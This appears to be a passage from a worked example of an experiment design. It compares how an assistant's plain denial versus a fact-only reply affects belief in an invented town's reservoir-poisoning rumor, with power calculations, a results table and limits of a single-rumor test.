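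Participants in all six groups read a short news item saying that an invented town has drained its reservoir without telling residents. Three of the groups also see a neighbor's post about poison before the chat. Everyone then reads a chat in which a resident asks an assistant for help with a letter complaining about the lack of notice. In four of the groups, the assistant's reply opens with a correction. Participants pick the letter's best sentence. A week later, they answer four inference questions, then rate their belief in the rumor and in a related true claim, and finally their trust in the assistant.

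The developer decides in advance that a difference below d = 0.20 would not justify retraining, so 392 people must finish in each group. If 80 percent return, each group needs 490 recruits, for a total of 2,940. Paying them $18 an hour, the rate in *Pushback in a Haystack*, for ten minutes each would cost less than $9,000. The developer also decides in advance that the main comparison will be between the inference scores of the two groups that see the rumor and then a reply.

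| Group | Inference score (0–10) | Belief in the poisoning (0–10) | Belief that the town gave no notice, which is true (0–10) | Trust in the assistant (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never exposed | 3.0 | 2.6 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Rumor only | 4.2 | 4.0 | 7.1 | 4.8 |
| Rumor, then plain denial | 3.3 | 2.8 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Rumor, then fact-only | 3.7 | 3.4 | 7.0 | 4.9 |
| Plain denial only | 3.1 | 2.6 | 6.9 | 4.8 |
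| Fact-only, no rumor | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.0 | 5.0 |

If the standard deviation on the 0–10 scales is 2 points, the 95 percent interval around any difference between two groups extends 0.28 points each way.

Among people who had seen the rumor, both replies helped, and the plain denial helped more. Its inference score was 0.4 points lower than the fact-only reply's (interval 0.12 to 0.68; d = 0.20). The developer should have the assistant state and deny the rumor when a user has already raised it.

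Newcomers who read the denial scored 0.1 points higher than people who had never heard of the poison. The interval runs from −0.18 to 0.38, so the result shows no sign of a backfire but doesn't rule out one of up to d = 0.19. A developer who wants to detect a smaller backfire would need larger groups.

The denial had a drawback that the belief ratings would not have shown. Among people who had read the rumor, those who then read the denial were 0.5 points less sure that the town had given no notice than those who read the fact-only reply. They may have taken the denial as a defense of the town in general. The developer could add "The town didn't tell residents beforehand" to the reply and test it again. Trust barely differed between the groups, so it gives no reason to prefer either style.

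All of this concerns one rumor. If the advantage of the plain denial varies from rumor to rumor with a standard deviation of 0.15, a result from a single rumor could easily be 0.29 away from the average across rumors, however many people take part. An advantage of 0.20 for the reservoir rumor could therefore appear even if plain denials had no advantage on average. Dividing the same readers among a dozen rumors would cut that uncertainty to about 0.08 and add little work beyond writing them.
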